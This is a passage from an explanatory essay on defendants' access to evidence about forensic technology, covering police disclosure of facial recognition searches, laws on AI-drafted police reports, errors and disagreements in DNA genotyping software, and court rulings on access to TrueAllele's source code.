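He never got the eleven items. Prosecutors said they could not supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency*. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He had always denied the robbery, but he pleaded guilty to a reduced charge and went home to his children. Lerer told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves.

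The Brady rule is weaker in any case that ends in a guilty plea, as most American criminal cases do. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over, before a plea, evidence that merely undermines their witnesses. Much of what a face search reveals is evidence of this kind.

### Miles and the investigative lead

Someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in June 2021. The next day, police showed an informant street footage recorded two blocks away a few minutes before the shooting. The informant had not seen the shooting but identified two men in the footage by their nicknames, Fat Daddy and Parkz, and gave police their Instagram names. An officer ran Fat Daddy's profile picture through a facial recognition search and reported a "positive match" with Tybear Miles. The informant then confirmed that Miles's mugshot showed Fat Daddy.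 Miles's sister and a former girlfriend recognised him in stills from about 90 minutes before the shooting. No witness identified him as the gunman, and no camera had recorded the killing. A bystander had given police a note that gave the gunman's surname as Collins.

Miles asked for the same thirteen items as Arteaga, and the trial judge granted them all. The State handed over four pages of search results. One search had ranked Miles eighth of ten, behind other people. The State also produced a letter from the state police saying they had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

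The State appealed, arguing that the search was only an "investigatory tool". It did not plan to mention the search at trial, and it said that the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. The state's Attorney General accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic facts, such as the image used and the matches found, but opposed access to the system's inner workings without a strong need.

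The State's argument is more persuasive here than it would have been in Arteaga's case. The informant had picked out Fat Daddy before anyone ran a search, and had given police his former girlfriend's name and address, so detectives could have asked her who he was. Police also follow up anonymous tips and hunches without listing each one for the defence. But Miles disputed that they would have found him without the software, and he could hardly argue this without knowing what the software had contributed.

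In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), decided on 24 June, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that a lead is irrelevant if prosecutors don't use it at trial. Justice Fasciale gave three ways in which the defence might use the information:

- **To impeach the identifications.** Police had used the search to obtain a mugshot of Miles but apparently not of Parkz or anyone else, and the people they interviewed had seen only images from before the shooting.
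- **To challenge the investigation.** Miles's lawyer could ask the officers how they had used the software and what they knew about its reliability.
- **To point to another suspect.** The searches had returned other people, some of them ranked above Miles.

The last of these, that someone ranked above Miles might have been the real Fat Daddy, seems the weakest on the facts because two people who knew Miles well had recognised him in the footage. The challenge to the investigation is stronger. An officer who writes "positive match" when the software has returned a list of possible candidates has overstated the result, and a jury may wonder whether he overstated other evidence too.

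The court ordered the State to disclose which tools it had used and how it had used them. The order covers the software's name, maker, version and performance measures, information on the database and the operator, the probe image with any edits, and the matching photos. The court called such basic information "the minimum necessary" for a fair trial in most cases.

The court refused to treat Arteaga's thirteen items as a checklist for every case, and it reversed the order requiring production of source code and other proprietary material. Miles can ask for that material again if he shows a particularised need, the test that New Jersey courts took from *State v. Pickett*, a case about DNA software. Miles's lawyer had told the justices that he did not know whether the source code would help.

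Disclosing the basic facts before the code seems sensible. A defence expert who knows the product's name and version can look up its results in federal tests, and can judge from the probe image whether the search had any chance of working. Many cases will need nothing more. The code may matter in a few, but the expert can explain why only after seeing the basic facts.

The ruling does not solve Arteaga's problem, because the court left the trial judge to decide what should happen if the State cannot find the information. If the usual result is a small delay, police have little reason to keep records or to choose suppliers that will share them. The ruling also binds only New Jersey's courts and relies partly on the state's open-file rule. In a state with narrower rules, a defendant might still face the standard that Lynch failed to meet.

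### How often police tell the accused

None of these rights helps a defendant who doesn't know about the search. The best evidence on how many defendants know comes from The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). Its reporters asked more than 100 police departments for records, and 30 supplied arrest records covering over 1,000 investigations in the previous four years. The reporters compared these with court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached had not known that police used the software.

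Miami kept the most detailed records. Its police ran 2,500 face searches in four years, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested, or about 12 people, had been told about the searches. The county's chief prosecutor said that in the vast majority of cases the police had not told her office either. Prosecutors therefore could not have disclosed most of the searches.

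The Miami figure may be somewhat too low. The Post could not reach everyone, and the police said that in an unspecified number of cases they had used the software only to find the social media accounts of people they already knew about. The national sample includes only departments that admitted using facial recognition and agreed to share records, and more secretive departments may well tell even fewer people.

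Some police deliberately avoided disclosing that they had used face recognition. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, added the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to each search result, although the department said it would reveal the source if asked in a criminal case. In Louisiana, a detective swore that a "credible source" had pointed him to Quran Reid, a man from Atlanta, when the source was a face search. Reid spent six days in jail for a crime in a state he said he had never visited, and learned about the software from his lawyer.

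Police seem to disclose more consistently when a clear rule requires it. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use since the state began requiring disclosure in 2022. Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure after seeing the Post's findings, but the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 earlier arrests.

More recent evidence suggests that record-keeping is still poor. On 17 November 2026, a New York City watchdog reported gaps in the NYPD's training, oversight and records for facial recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in the city, has counted seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. One of the men arrested, who was 6 feet 2 inches tall, said the police had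 been looking for someone who was 5 feet 6.

Police can also disclose a search that found a match and leave out one that didn't. In 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. An officer from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, where an analyst had also run the search on Lynch, reported a match to Dillon with "Similarity: 93%". Dillon spent a night in jail the following August, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

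Dillon sued, and his lawyers found further records during the case. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) describes the allegations in their proposed new complaint of 30 November. They allege that three days after the match, an analyst in the same sheriff's office ran the picture through several facial recognition programs "with negative results", and that nobody told the investigating police. The lawyers believe that prosecutors and the judge who signed the warrant never heard about it. They also say that the investigating officer left out a search of licence plate readers that had found no trace of Dillon's vehicles. The city opposes the new complaint, and the court has not yet decided whether to accept it.

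If the allegations are true, the failed searches were clearly favourable evidence held by the police, so the Brady duty would have covered them had the case gone to trial. But Brady protects the fairness of trials and does not control what a judge sees before signing an arrest warrant. Dillon's lawyers got the records only because he could sue after the charges were dropped. To protect people like him, police would have to attach every search, including the failed ones, to the warrant request. They would also have to explain the similarity score, because a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person, and each developer uses its own scale.

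### Police reports that AI helped to write

Defence lawyers often rely on the police report to learn what the police did, and some officers now use AI to write it. Products such as Axon's Draft One use a language model to turn body-camera audio into a draft, which the officer edits and signs. If a report says that a suspect "became aggressive", a lawyer cross-examining the officer will want to know whether he remembers this or merely left in a phrase that the software produced from raised voices.

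Utah and California both passed laws on this in 2025. Utah's Senate Bill 180, in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report that contains text from generative AI. The officer must also certify that he has checked the report for accuracy. The disclaimer gives the defence a reason to ask questions, but Utah's law does not require the police to keep the first draft, so the defence may have nothing to compare with the final version.

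California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires each police agency to have a policy under which any report written wholly or partly with AI must say so prominently and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. A lawyer who obtains the recordings, the draft and the signed report can compare them to see which statements the officer added, changed or left alone.

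Under the California law, a defence lawyer still has to request the draft through ordinary discovery. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's own statement. This is fair, since the officer did not write it, but the rule makes it harder for a lawyer to argue that the officer changed his story when the draft and the final report differ.

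## Testing DNA software: what running it shows and what reading the code shows

Hunter Anderson's lawyers could run TrueAllele on about 27,000 DNA profiles but could not read its source code. Whether they needed the code depends on which faults a tester can find by running the software and which by reading the code. Working through a small part of the calculation by hand makes this easier to judge.

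### How the software reaches its number

A forensic laboratory examines about twenty locations in a person's DNA. At each location, the person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. The two may be the same. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and produces a chart with a peak for every allele it detects. If a sample contains plenty of DNA from only one person, each location shows one or two clear peaks, and different laboratories will get the same profile.

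Mixtures are harder. Suppose two people left DNA and a location shows alleles A, B and C. If no allele is missing, the two people could have six pairs of genotypes: AA with BC, BB with AC, CC with AB, AB with AC, AB with BC, or AC with BC. Peak heights help to choose between them. If A and B are tall and C is short, one person probably has AB and left most of the DNA.

In a faint sample, the laboratory may fail to detect an allele that is present (drop-out) or pick up a stray one (drop-in). Copying the DNA also creates small false peaks, called stutter, next to the real ones. Laboratories therefore usually ignore peaks below a set height, so they miss some real alleles.

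A probabilistic genotyping program tries many combinations of contributors and calculates how probable the chart would be under each. Simple programs consider only which alleles appear. TrueAllele, its competitor STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix also use peak heights. The analyst has to choose how many contributors to assume, as in Anderson's case.

The effect of drop-out is easiest to see at one location in a sample from one person. The suspect has alleles A and B, but the laboratory detects only A. In the population, one in ten alleles at this location is an A. In this example, *d* is the probability that any one allele drops out, and there is no drop-in.

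If the suspect left the DNA, the laboratory detected his A and missed his B, which has probability *d*(1 − *d*). If a stranger left it, there are two possibilities:

- The stranger has two copies of A (probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), and at least one of them showed up (1 − *d*²).
- The stranger has one A and some other allele (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18), and only the A showed up (*d*(1 − *d*)).

The likelihood ratio is therefore

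$$\frac{d(1-d)}{0.01\,(1-d^2)+0.18\,d(1-d)}$$

| Drop-out probability *d* | Likelihood ratio | Direction of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 | Slightly against the suspect being the source |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | For |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | For |

If drop-out is very rare, the missing B is a reason to think that someone else left the DNA. The more common drop-out is, the less surprising the missing B becomes. It and the shared A balance when *d* is a little over 1.2%, and above that the shared A outweighs it. Nobody can look up the right value of *d*, because it depends on how much DNA the person left, how badly it has decayed and how the laboratory processed it. Programs estimate it from experiments and from the sample itself, so two competent designers can disagree about it without either having made a programming error.

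The program then multiplies the ratios from all the locations, on the assumption that people inherit the alleles at different locations independently. Suppose both of the suspect's alleles show up clearly at a location and each has a frequency of 0.1. A stranger would have the same pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the ratio is 50. Eight such locations give a combined ratio of 50⁸, or about 39 trillion.

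Differences between models also multiply across locations. Raising *d* from 0.01 to 0.3 makes the ratio in the table about 5.3 times as large, and across ten such locations the combined ratio would be about 18 million times as large. A good program would not keep *d* at 0.01 after ten alleles had gone missing, but much smaller disagreements at each location can still multiply into a large one.

### Running the program and reading the code

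To test a program by running it, a laboratory mixes DNA from people whose profiles it knows, then uses the program to compare each mixture with the profiles of people who contributed and people who did not. A likelihood ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is a false inclusion, and a ratio below 1 for a contributor is a false exclusion. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022) reports over 2,600 analyses using more than 280 mixtures of two to five people. This kind of test checks the laboratory work, the statistical method and the code together, and the tester doesn't need the source code.

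The error rates apply only to samples like those tested, and even for those samples they are estimates. If a program wrongly includes none of 1,000 non-contributors, its true error rate could still be 0.3%, because a program with that rate would wrongly include no one in about one such test in twenty.

Very large ratios are harder still to check. A program is well calibrated if, say, a ratio of 1,000 turns up 1,000 times as often for contributors as for non-contributors. Checking a ratio of a billion this way would take more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, or a statistical shortcut that concentrates on the rare profiles most likely to match. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) for the US standards institute NIST, quotes a 2024 article by STRmix's developers that makes this point. Anderson's ratio of 11.5 trillion is too large to test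 directly.

Reading the code checks whether the program does what its published method describes, including in situations nobody thought to test. STRmix makes many random choices, whose sequence is determined by a number called the seed. Older versions calculated the seed by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second at which the program started. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so every run started then had a seed of zero. The developers list this fault in STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*. Repeating a run during that hour would not have shown analysts how much the random choices mattered. A programmer could have spotted the fault in one line of code, while tests during office hours could have missed it.

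A code review can miss a weakness in the method itself, because the code may still do exactly what its designers intended. EuroForMix is designed to estimate quantities such as each person's share of the DNA twice, once assuming that the suspect contributed and once assuming that he did not. According to *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023), this is why it gives many non-contributors ratios close to 1 when STRmix gives them much lower ones. Three of the article's authors developed STRmix, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the claim by running both programs on known mixtures.

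### New York's undisclosed function

New York City's medical examiner built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. A state commission had approved it based on tests of 439 DNA mixtures from two or three people. The office began using FST in April 2011, withdrew it almost immediately to fix a problem, and brought it back in June with a new function that the office did not report to the commission.

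Defence lawyers and student interns ran their own program, reQBT, on the data from FST's tests before they had FST's source code, according to an account published by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. Their results often matched FST's but sometimes did not, and they worried that their own program was at fault. The cause became clear only after a federal judge ordered the city to hand over the code in 2016 and a defence expert, Nathan Adams, reviewed it.

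The new function removed a location from the calculation when the alleles found there were very common, with a cutoff of 97% for their combined frequency in any of four population groups, as Buckleton and Curran (2020) explain in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*. These sums sometimes exceeded 100%, which should be impossible, so the office left such locations out.

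A location like this usually reveals little, because about 94% of people (0.97²) have no allele outside the set. But for someone in the other 6%, it may be good evidence of innocence. Suppose the other locations give a suspect a ratio of 50, and this one gives 0.1 because one of his alleles is missing from the sample. The combined ratio should be 5, which the office would describe as "limited" support for the prosecution. With the location removed, the ratio is 50, or "moderate" support, and neither he nor the jury would know that the program had discarded evidence in his favour.

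Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the function's effect by running the program with it on and off. Their group included Adams and two Legal Aid Society staff. The function removed at least one location in 104 of the city's 439 test mixtures. It changed the verbal description of the evidence in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA. Three correct inclusions became false exclusions, and one false exclusion became a correct inclusion.

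They compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors. The description changed in 115 of the 28,000 comparisons, nearly always where the evidence was fairly weak. Five comparisons became false inclusions and five others stopped being false inclusions, so the total was 23 with or without the function.

If the city had tested the altered program on these mixtures and looked only at the total number of false inclusions, it would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to read the code to find the function, but reading it could not show how often the function changed a result. That required running both versions. The effect was small overall but could still have been important for a defendant whose ratio was already close to 1.

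The city replied in a 2017 affidavit by an assistant director, Eugene Lien, that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not need the commission's approval. This is hard to accept, because a rule about which evidence to count is part of a method, and the office's publications and sworn testimony had described a different one. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence, though, that the city had meant to disadvantage defendants, and attributed the function to a sloppy repair.

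### Errors in STRmix and in a breath tester

In December 2014 Queensland's health department found a case in which STRmix had miscalculated. The fault could arise only in DNA mixtures from three or four people that included a known person (such as the victim), the suspect and at least one stranger. It also required an unlikely coincidence, which usually meant that the analyst had assumed more contributors than the chart required. The developers issued a corrected version within a week, according to their statement, STRmix (2016).

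The Courier-Mail, a Queensland newspaper, reported that the fault had affected 60 criminal cases. The developers replied that the article contained errors, but gave no figure of their own for Queensland. They reported that South Australia had found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000 and had reissued five statements containing six ratios. The largest change was from about 13 million to 500,000. Another ratio fell from 2 to 1, which removed the little support it had given the prosecution. New Zealand had found seven profiles that needed review among about 3,700 and had reissued nothing. The developers knew of no false inclusion or retrial in either country.

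Most of these changes are modest, and a jury would probably treat 500,000 much like 13 million. What the fault implies about testing is more worrying. The developers acknowledge that they had not specifically tested the combination of circumstances that caused it. At South Australia's rate, a study of 439 mixtures, the size of New York's, would have had about a two-in-three chance of including no affected mixture. According to the developers' list, very few results changed outside Queensland, which suggests that a laboratory's habits can expose a fault that rarely appears elsewhere.

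By May 2024 the list contained fifteen coding faults that could change a ratio. Most had small effects, but one could produce a false exclusion when a count passed about 2.1 billion, the largest value the program could store for it. The developers had corrected that fault in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. A test of the software therefore applies only to the version tested, and an expert needs to know which version the laboratory used.

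The list also partly supports developers' argument that outsiders can find faults without the source code. Another laboratory found the first fault by repeating the calculations by hand from the published formulas, and Queensland found the second in ordinary casework. But Queensland found it too late for anyone whose case had already relied on the wrong number, and the list cannot show what an independent reader of the code would have found earlier.

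A review of a breath tester's code had similarly mixed results. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest 7110, which police used on drivers. Experts who read its code found an error that could give a wrong result when a driver had to provide a third breath sample because the first two differed too much. Tests in which the first two samples agreed would not have run the faulty code. The court accepted the machine as generally reliable but required a correction.

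### Different programs, same evidence

Another way to test a program is to run a competing program on the same sample. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, Thompson (2023) examined a federal case from California in which two laboratories had analysed DNA from a drug package. Both results favoured the defendant. STRmix found the DNA evidence 24 times more probable if he had not contributed than if he had, whereas TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. The prosecution, which Thompson advised, tried to keep the STRmix result out of court. The case ended in a plea agreement without a ruling on the software.

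Thompson traced the gap to differences in modelling, in the threshold for peaks and in the estimated proportions of the mixture, and concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". Both developers replied after rerunning STRmix with other settings. Perlin, who works for TrueAllele's developer, published a commentary on the article with Butt and Wilson in the same journal (2024). STRmix's side replied in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023).

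| STRmix run by | Height below which it ignored peaks | People assumed | How many times more probable if he did not contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory in the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix's side | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
| STRmix's side | 25 | 3 | 20 |
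| STRmix's side | 10 | 3 | 4 |

According to the replies, the difference in data explains most of the gap. TrueAllele used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24, and with a low threshold STRmix came close to TrueAllele's answer. Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data yield more information. That is broadly right, but in their own figures STRmix gave a stronger result with 38 peaks (at a threshold of 20) than with 54 (at a threshold of 10). Some of the faintest peaks may be noise.

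The assumed number of contributors matters at least as much. At a threshold of 10, assuming a third contributor reduced the figure from millions to 4, although different teams did the two runs and may also have used different settings elsewhere. STRmix's side sees no sign of a third person in the sample and considers it wrong to add one. When the program allowed for either two or three contributors, at a threshold of 25, it gave a figure of about 17,000.

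Thompson wants analysts to repeat such runs in real cases and report any large differences. STRmix's side objects that the analyst would then have several numbers and no way to choose among them, which would tempt people to pick the one they liked. They argue that two conflicting weather forecasts show only that forecasts can differ, and that you need each forecaster's record to know which to believe. Disagreement does not identify the better answer, but a court that hears only "24" does not learn that a different threshold would have produced a number in the millions. A laboratory could fix its settings before seeing the result, report that result as its answer, and disclose how much other settings changed it.

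Comparisons across many samples can show how often programs disagree, which a single unusual case cannot. Butler and colleagues summarise 20 published comparisons, and one of the largest differences they report comes from a 2024 study of TrueAllele and STRmix by Greenspoon and others. In 152 comparisons on 48 test mixtures, the two programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other 52% of the time and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more 26% of the time. The difference might have changed the conclusion in 14 of the 152 comparisons. In the most extreme case, a four-person mixture in which the smallest contributor's DNA had decayed, one program's result strongly supported including a person and the other's strongly supported excluding the same person.

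A small gap between two programs' results can matter more than a large one. In another comparison, EuroForMix gave a ratio of about 10¹⁶ and MaSTR one of about 10²⁸. The second is nearly a trillion times the first, but both are overwhelming evidence. The gap between 0.5 and 50 is far smaller but much more likely to affect a verdict.

Agreement is better when laboratories use the same program and the same input. When three laboratories ran STRmix on the same 265 profiles, over 92% of the ratios were within a factor of ten. Comparing programs can also expose coding errors. A study of STRmix and EuroForMix found one in how EuroForMix handled stutter. But two programs that share a mistaken assumption will agree with each other, so agreement alone does not prove that either is right.

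### What the NIST review concluded

NIST published a draft of its review in 2021 and the final version in December 2024. Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for deciding who may have contributed to a mixture. They also say that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on the model and the analyst's assumptions. Researchers can test a program on many known samples to see whether its ratios support the correct conclusion and are well calibrated, but they cannot check the ratio in a particular case against a correct one.

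The reviewers set out to assess how reliable mixture interpretation was but decided they could not give a general answer, in large part because there is no true ratio. They also found that laboratories' public test summaries left out details an outsider would need, such as the individual ratios, the amounts of DNA and how many alleles the contributors shared. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their studies in private, but the reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

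They found that the tests analysts take to prove their competence are mostly too easy, because they use large amounts of DNA from only one or two people. On a harder test, a four-person mixture with missing alleles, participants reported likelihood ratios from 100 to 10²⁸ and made seven false exclusions. Participants assumed between three and five contributors and used different programs and hypotheses, so the spread cannot be attributed to the software alone.

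For a particular case, the review recommends looking at tests on known samples of similar complexity. If the evidence is a faint mixture of DNA from four people, an expert should ask how the program performed on such mixtures, since a good average over easier samples reveals little about harder ones. Butler and colleagues want professional bodies to set a standard format for these data and want laboratories to publish them, but NIST cannot require this.

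The review also warns that a likelihood ratio cannot show how or when the DNA arrived. Someone can pick up another person's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object the other person never touched. In a case like Anderson's, a perfect program could establish that his DNA was on the gun but not that he had held it, and neither running the software nor reading its code would help answer that question.

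More recent work is fairly favourable to the main programs. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review from April 2026, cites a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories in which STRmix performed consistently across different equipment and mixture proportions. It also reports that STRmix and EuroForMix generally give results within a factor of ten of each other for the same mixture. These findings make a gross fault in ordinary use less likely, but they are weaker evidence against a fault triggered by a rare combination of conditions, like the one in Queensland. The review also lists STRmix's proprietary code as a concern, citing the US federal courts' research centre on the importance of outside review.

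## When courts order access to forensic source code, and on what terms

Two defendants, Corey Pickett and Hunter Anderson, asked for the source code of the DNA analysis program TrueAllele. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, ordered access. Five years later, a federal appeals court refused Anderson's request. Mark Perlin, who founded the company that developed TrueAllele, was the prosecution's expert in both cases, and much of the evidence about the program was the same. The two courts disagreed about how much the code could reveal, and they were also answering different legal questions.

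### Admissibility, discovery and confrontation

American judges screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Some states still use the test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 ruling that excluded evidence from an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which requires judges to assess reliability themselves. They consider whether the method can be tested and has passed peer review, its error rate, the standards that govern it, and whether scientists in the field accept it.

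Under *Daubert*, the prosecution has to show that its method is more likely than not reliable, but not that the result is correct, because the defence can challenge the result at trial. Even so, in March 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six relatives had used, partly because the laboratory could not reliably handle so complex a mixture. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, defends that decision, which was not about the source code, against the government's appeal.

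A defendant can ask for source code as part of an argument about admissibility, saying that nobody can call the program reliable without reading its code, so the jury should not hear its result. If the judge thinks validation studies are enough, the defendant loses, even if the code would have helped his lawyer question the expert.

Discovery, the exchange of material before trial, is separate from admissibility. A defendant can be entitled to whatever he needs to challenge evidence even when that evidence is admissible. But discovery rules mostly cover what the prosecution holds, and the developer usually keeps the source code. If the developer claims the code is a trade secret, the defendant must show why he needs it.

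The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also gives the accused a right to confront the witnesses against him. In *People v. Wakefield*, a New York appeals court accepted in 2019 that TrueAllele's output was testimony, but held that Perlin was the witness behind it. Perlin had answered questions in court, so the judges found no violation. New York's highest court upheld the use of the program in 2022. However, a lawyer who cannot see the code cannot check Perlin's answer about whether it contains an error.

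The US Supreme Court strengthened the right to confrontation in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), which stops an expert from passing on an absent analyst's findings to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that lower courts are split on whether an expert may still rely on such findings without disclosing them. A strict reading of *Smith* might bring more laboratory analysts into court, but an analyst who only runs the software will rarely know what is in its code.

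### Pickett and Anderson side by side

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Pickett and another man. Traditional DNA analysis linked Pickett to a ski mask found along his route, and TrueAllele also linked him to a revolver. No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so prosecutors asked for a *Frye* hearing. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, design documents, bug reports and records of changes.

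The trial judge refused, and the appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant facing novel DNA software can have these materials under a protective order if he shows a particularised need. A judge deciding whether he has done so must consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
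4. anything else particular to the case.

Pickett did not have to identify a fault in advance. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs and wrote a 24-page declaration on what he needed from TrueAllele and why. The defence itemised its request and supplied a protective order that an Illinois court had used for STRmix. For the last factor, the judges relied on the fact that there is no true value to check a likelihood ratio against. They contrasted this with an earlier case in which a defendant wanted a ballistics scanner's algorithms but gave the court nothing concrete.

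| | *Pickett* (2021) | *Anderson* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judges | What may the defence see before a *Frye* hearing? | Did prosecutors show that the method was reliable under *Daubert*? |
| What the defence had or could use | Published methods, studies, online testing, and an offer to view the code on strict terms | The algorithm, a log of code changes, test records, and a computer running the program |
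| Validation studies | 36, seven of them peer reviewed | 42, eight of them peer reviewed |
| Perlin's part in the peer-reviewed studies | Wrote or co-wrote six and advised on the seventh | Co-wrote seven |
| Whose acceptance counts | DNA scientists and computer scientists | DNA scientists |
| Result | Code and development records under a protective order | No code |

The judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same studies. The New Jersey court wanted evaluation by people with no stake in the program, and noted that none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly implemented the published method. Bove answered that anonymous, independent scientists had reviewed the articles before publication, and that lawyers could question Perlin about his role at trial. Peer review offers some protection against a badly designed study, but a reviewer who sees only an article cannot tell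 whether the code contains a rare fault that the study's samples never triggered.

They also disagreed about who belongs to the relevant scientific community. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists because TrueAllele implements a statistical method in software. Bove saw no obvious limit to that reasoning, since most sciences now use software. His concern is fair, but it is a stronger argument against requiring computer scientists' approval for admissibility than against letting one of them look for mistakes.

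Anderson's defence also made a weak argument about errors. One of its experts testified that software contains on average six errors per thousand lines. In *Pickett*, Perlin estimated that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines, which would imply roughly a thousand errors. But the average doesn't show how many of those errors would change a likelihood ratio rather than, for example, misplace a button on the screen. Bove called the argument speculation. The prosecution could point to a false-positive rate of 0.005% in one study, and to five unrelated programs that Cybergenetics had run on the profiles from the case. All five gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. Although the company ran the comparison itself, the agreement is good evidence against a large coding error in that calculation, because separate teams are unlikely to have made the same one.

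Bove also suggests that the defence could have compared TrueAllele's change log with other programs' source code. This is much less convincing, because another program's code cannot show whether TrueAllele's code does what its developer intended.

The New Jersey court overstated its case too. It opened by citing errors that analysts had found after STRmix "was forced to reveal its source code", but later accepted that testing had uncovered them first. Its better argument was about how little harm disclosure would do. The state's Attorney General conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution, and everyone agreed that some protective order could work. The judges added that if the code was sound, everyone would benefit from learning that before the trial.

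### What Anderson leaves open

Bove wrote that "*Daubert* is not a criminal discovery device" and pointed to other rules that protect defendants. He did not decide whether any of those rules would have entitled Anderson to the code.

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors to share certain material that they hold and to disclose what their experts will say and why. A defence lawyer could argue that the code is part of the basis for Perlin's opinion. Prosecutors would probably reply that they never had the code. The defence could then argue that Cybergenetics had joined the prosecution team, because it analysed the profiles at the police's request and Perlin, its founder, testified for the government. A New Jersey appeals court was receptive to a similar argument about the New York police in Francisco Arteaga's case.

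The Brady rule would clearly apply if prosecutors knew of a fault that affected the result, but it gives little help to a defendant searching for an unknown fault.

Bove also mentioned that a judge can exclude an expert's testimony if the expert won't answer questions during cross-examination. If a lawyer asks exactly how the program handled a missing allele and the expert refuses to answer because the code is secret, the judge could make the prosecution either provide the answer or give up the evidence. Anderson pleaded guilty before any such cross-examination. Most American defendants also plead guilty, so the cross-examination Bove relied on will seldom take place.

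### How other courts have ruled

Most judges have refused access. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 24 state cases, including some in which the judge considered the code only when deciding whether to admit the results. Trial or appeals courts ordered access in three of the 24, and a higher court reversed one of those orders. The list leaves out federal cases.

Many of the refusals go back to *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania murder appeal. Three experts found the defendant's DNA profile consistent with a sample from the victim's fingernails, but their figures ranged from one in 13,000 to the one in 189 billion that Perlin calculated with his program, TrueAllele. The court held that scientists could validate TrueAllele without its code, and cited two published studies without mentioning that Perlin had co-written both. Courts in California, Florida, New York, Ohio and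 Tennessee then relied on *Foley*, and the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, called the result a "house of cards". In *How Courts Understand DNA Evidence*, Perlin (2025) counts 49 wins in 51 US challenges to the program's admissibility. These wins are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the courts did not assess the program independently.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California appeals court reversed an order granting Martell Chubbs access to the source code. It held in January 2015 that he had not shown enough need to overcome the company's trade secret. In Virginia, a Fairfax County court ordered production of the code in 2019 for defendant Clark Watson. Cybergenetics did not move to quash the request, and the court issued a protective order the following year.

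Pennsylvania courts have since qualified *Foley*. In 2014 a jury convicted Ralph Skundrich of a 2002 sexual assault, and he received a sentence of 65½ to 131 years. The county laboratory put the chance that the DNA on the victim's shirt came from another white man at one in 630,000. Perlin testified that a match to Skundrich was 4.4 quadrillion times more probable than a coincidental match. Skundrich later argued that his lawyer should have asked for the source code.

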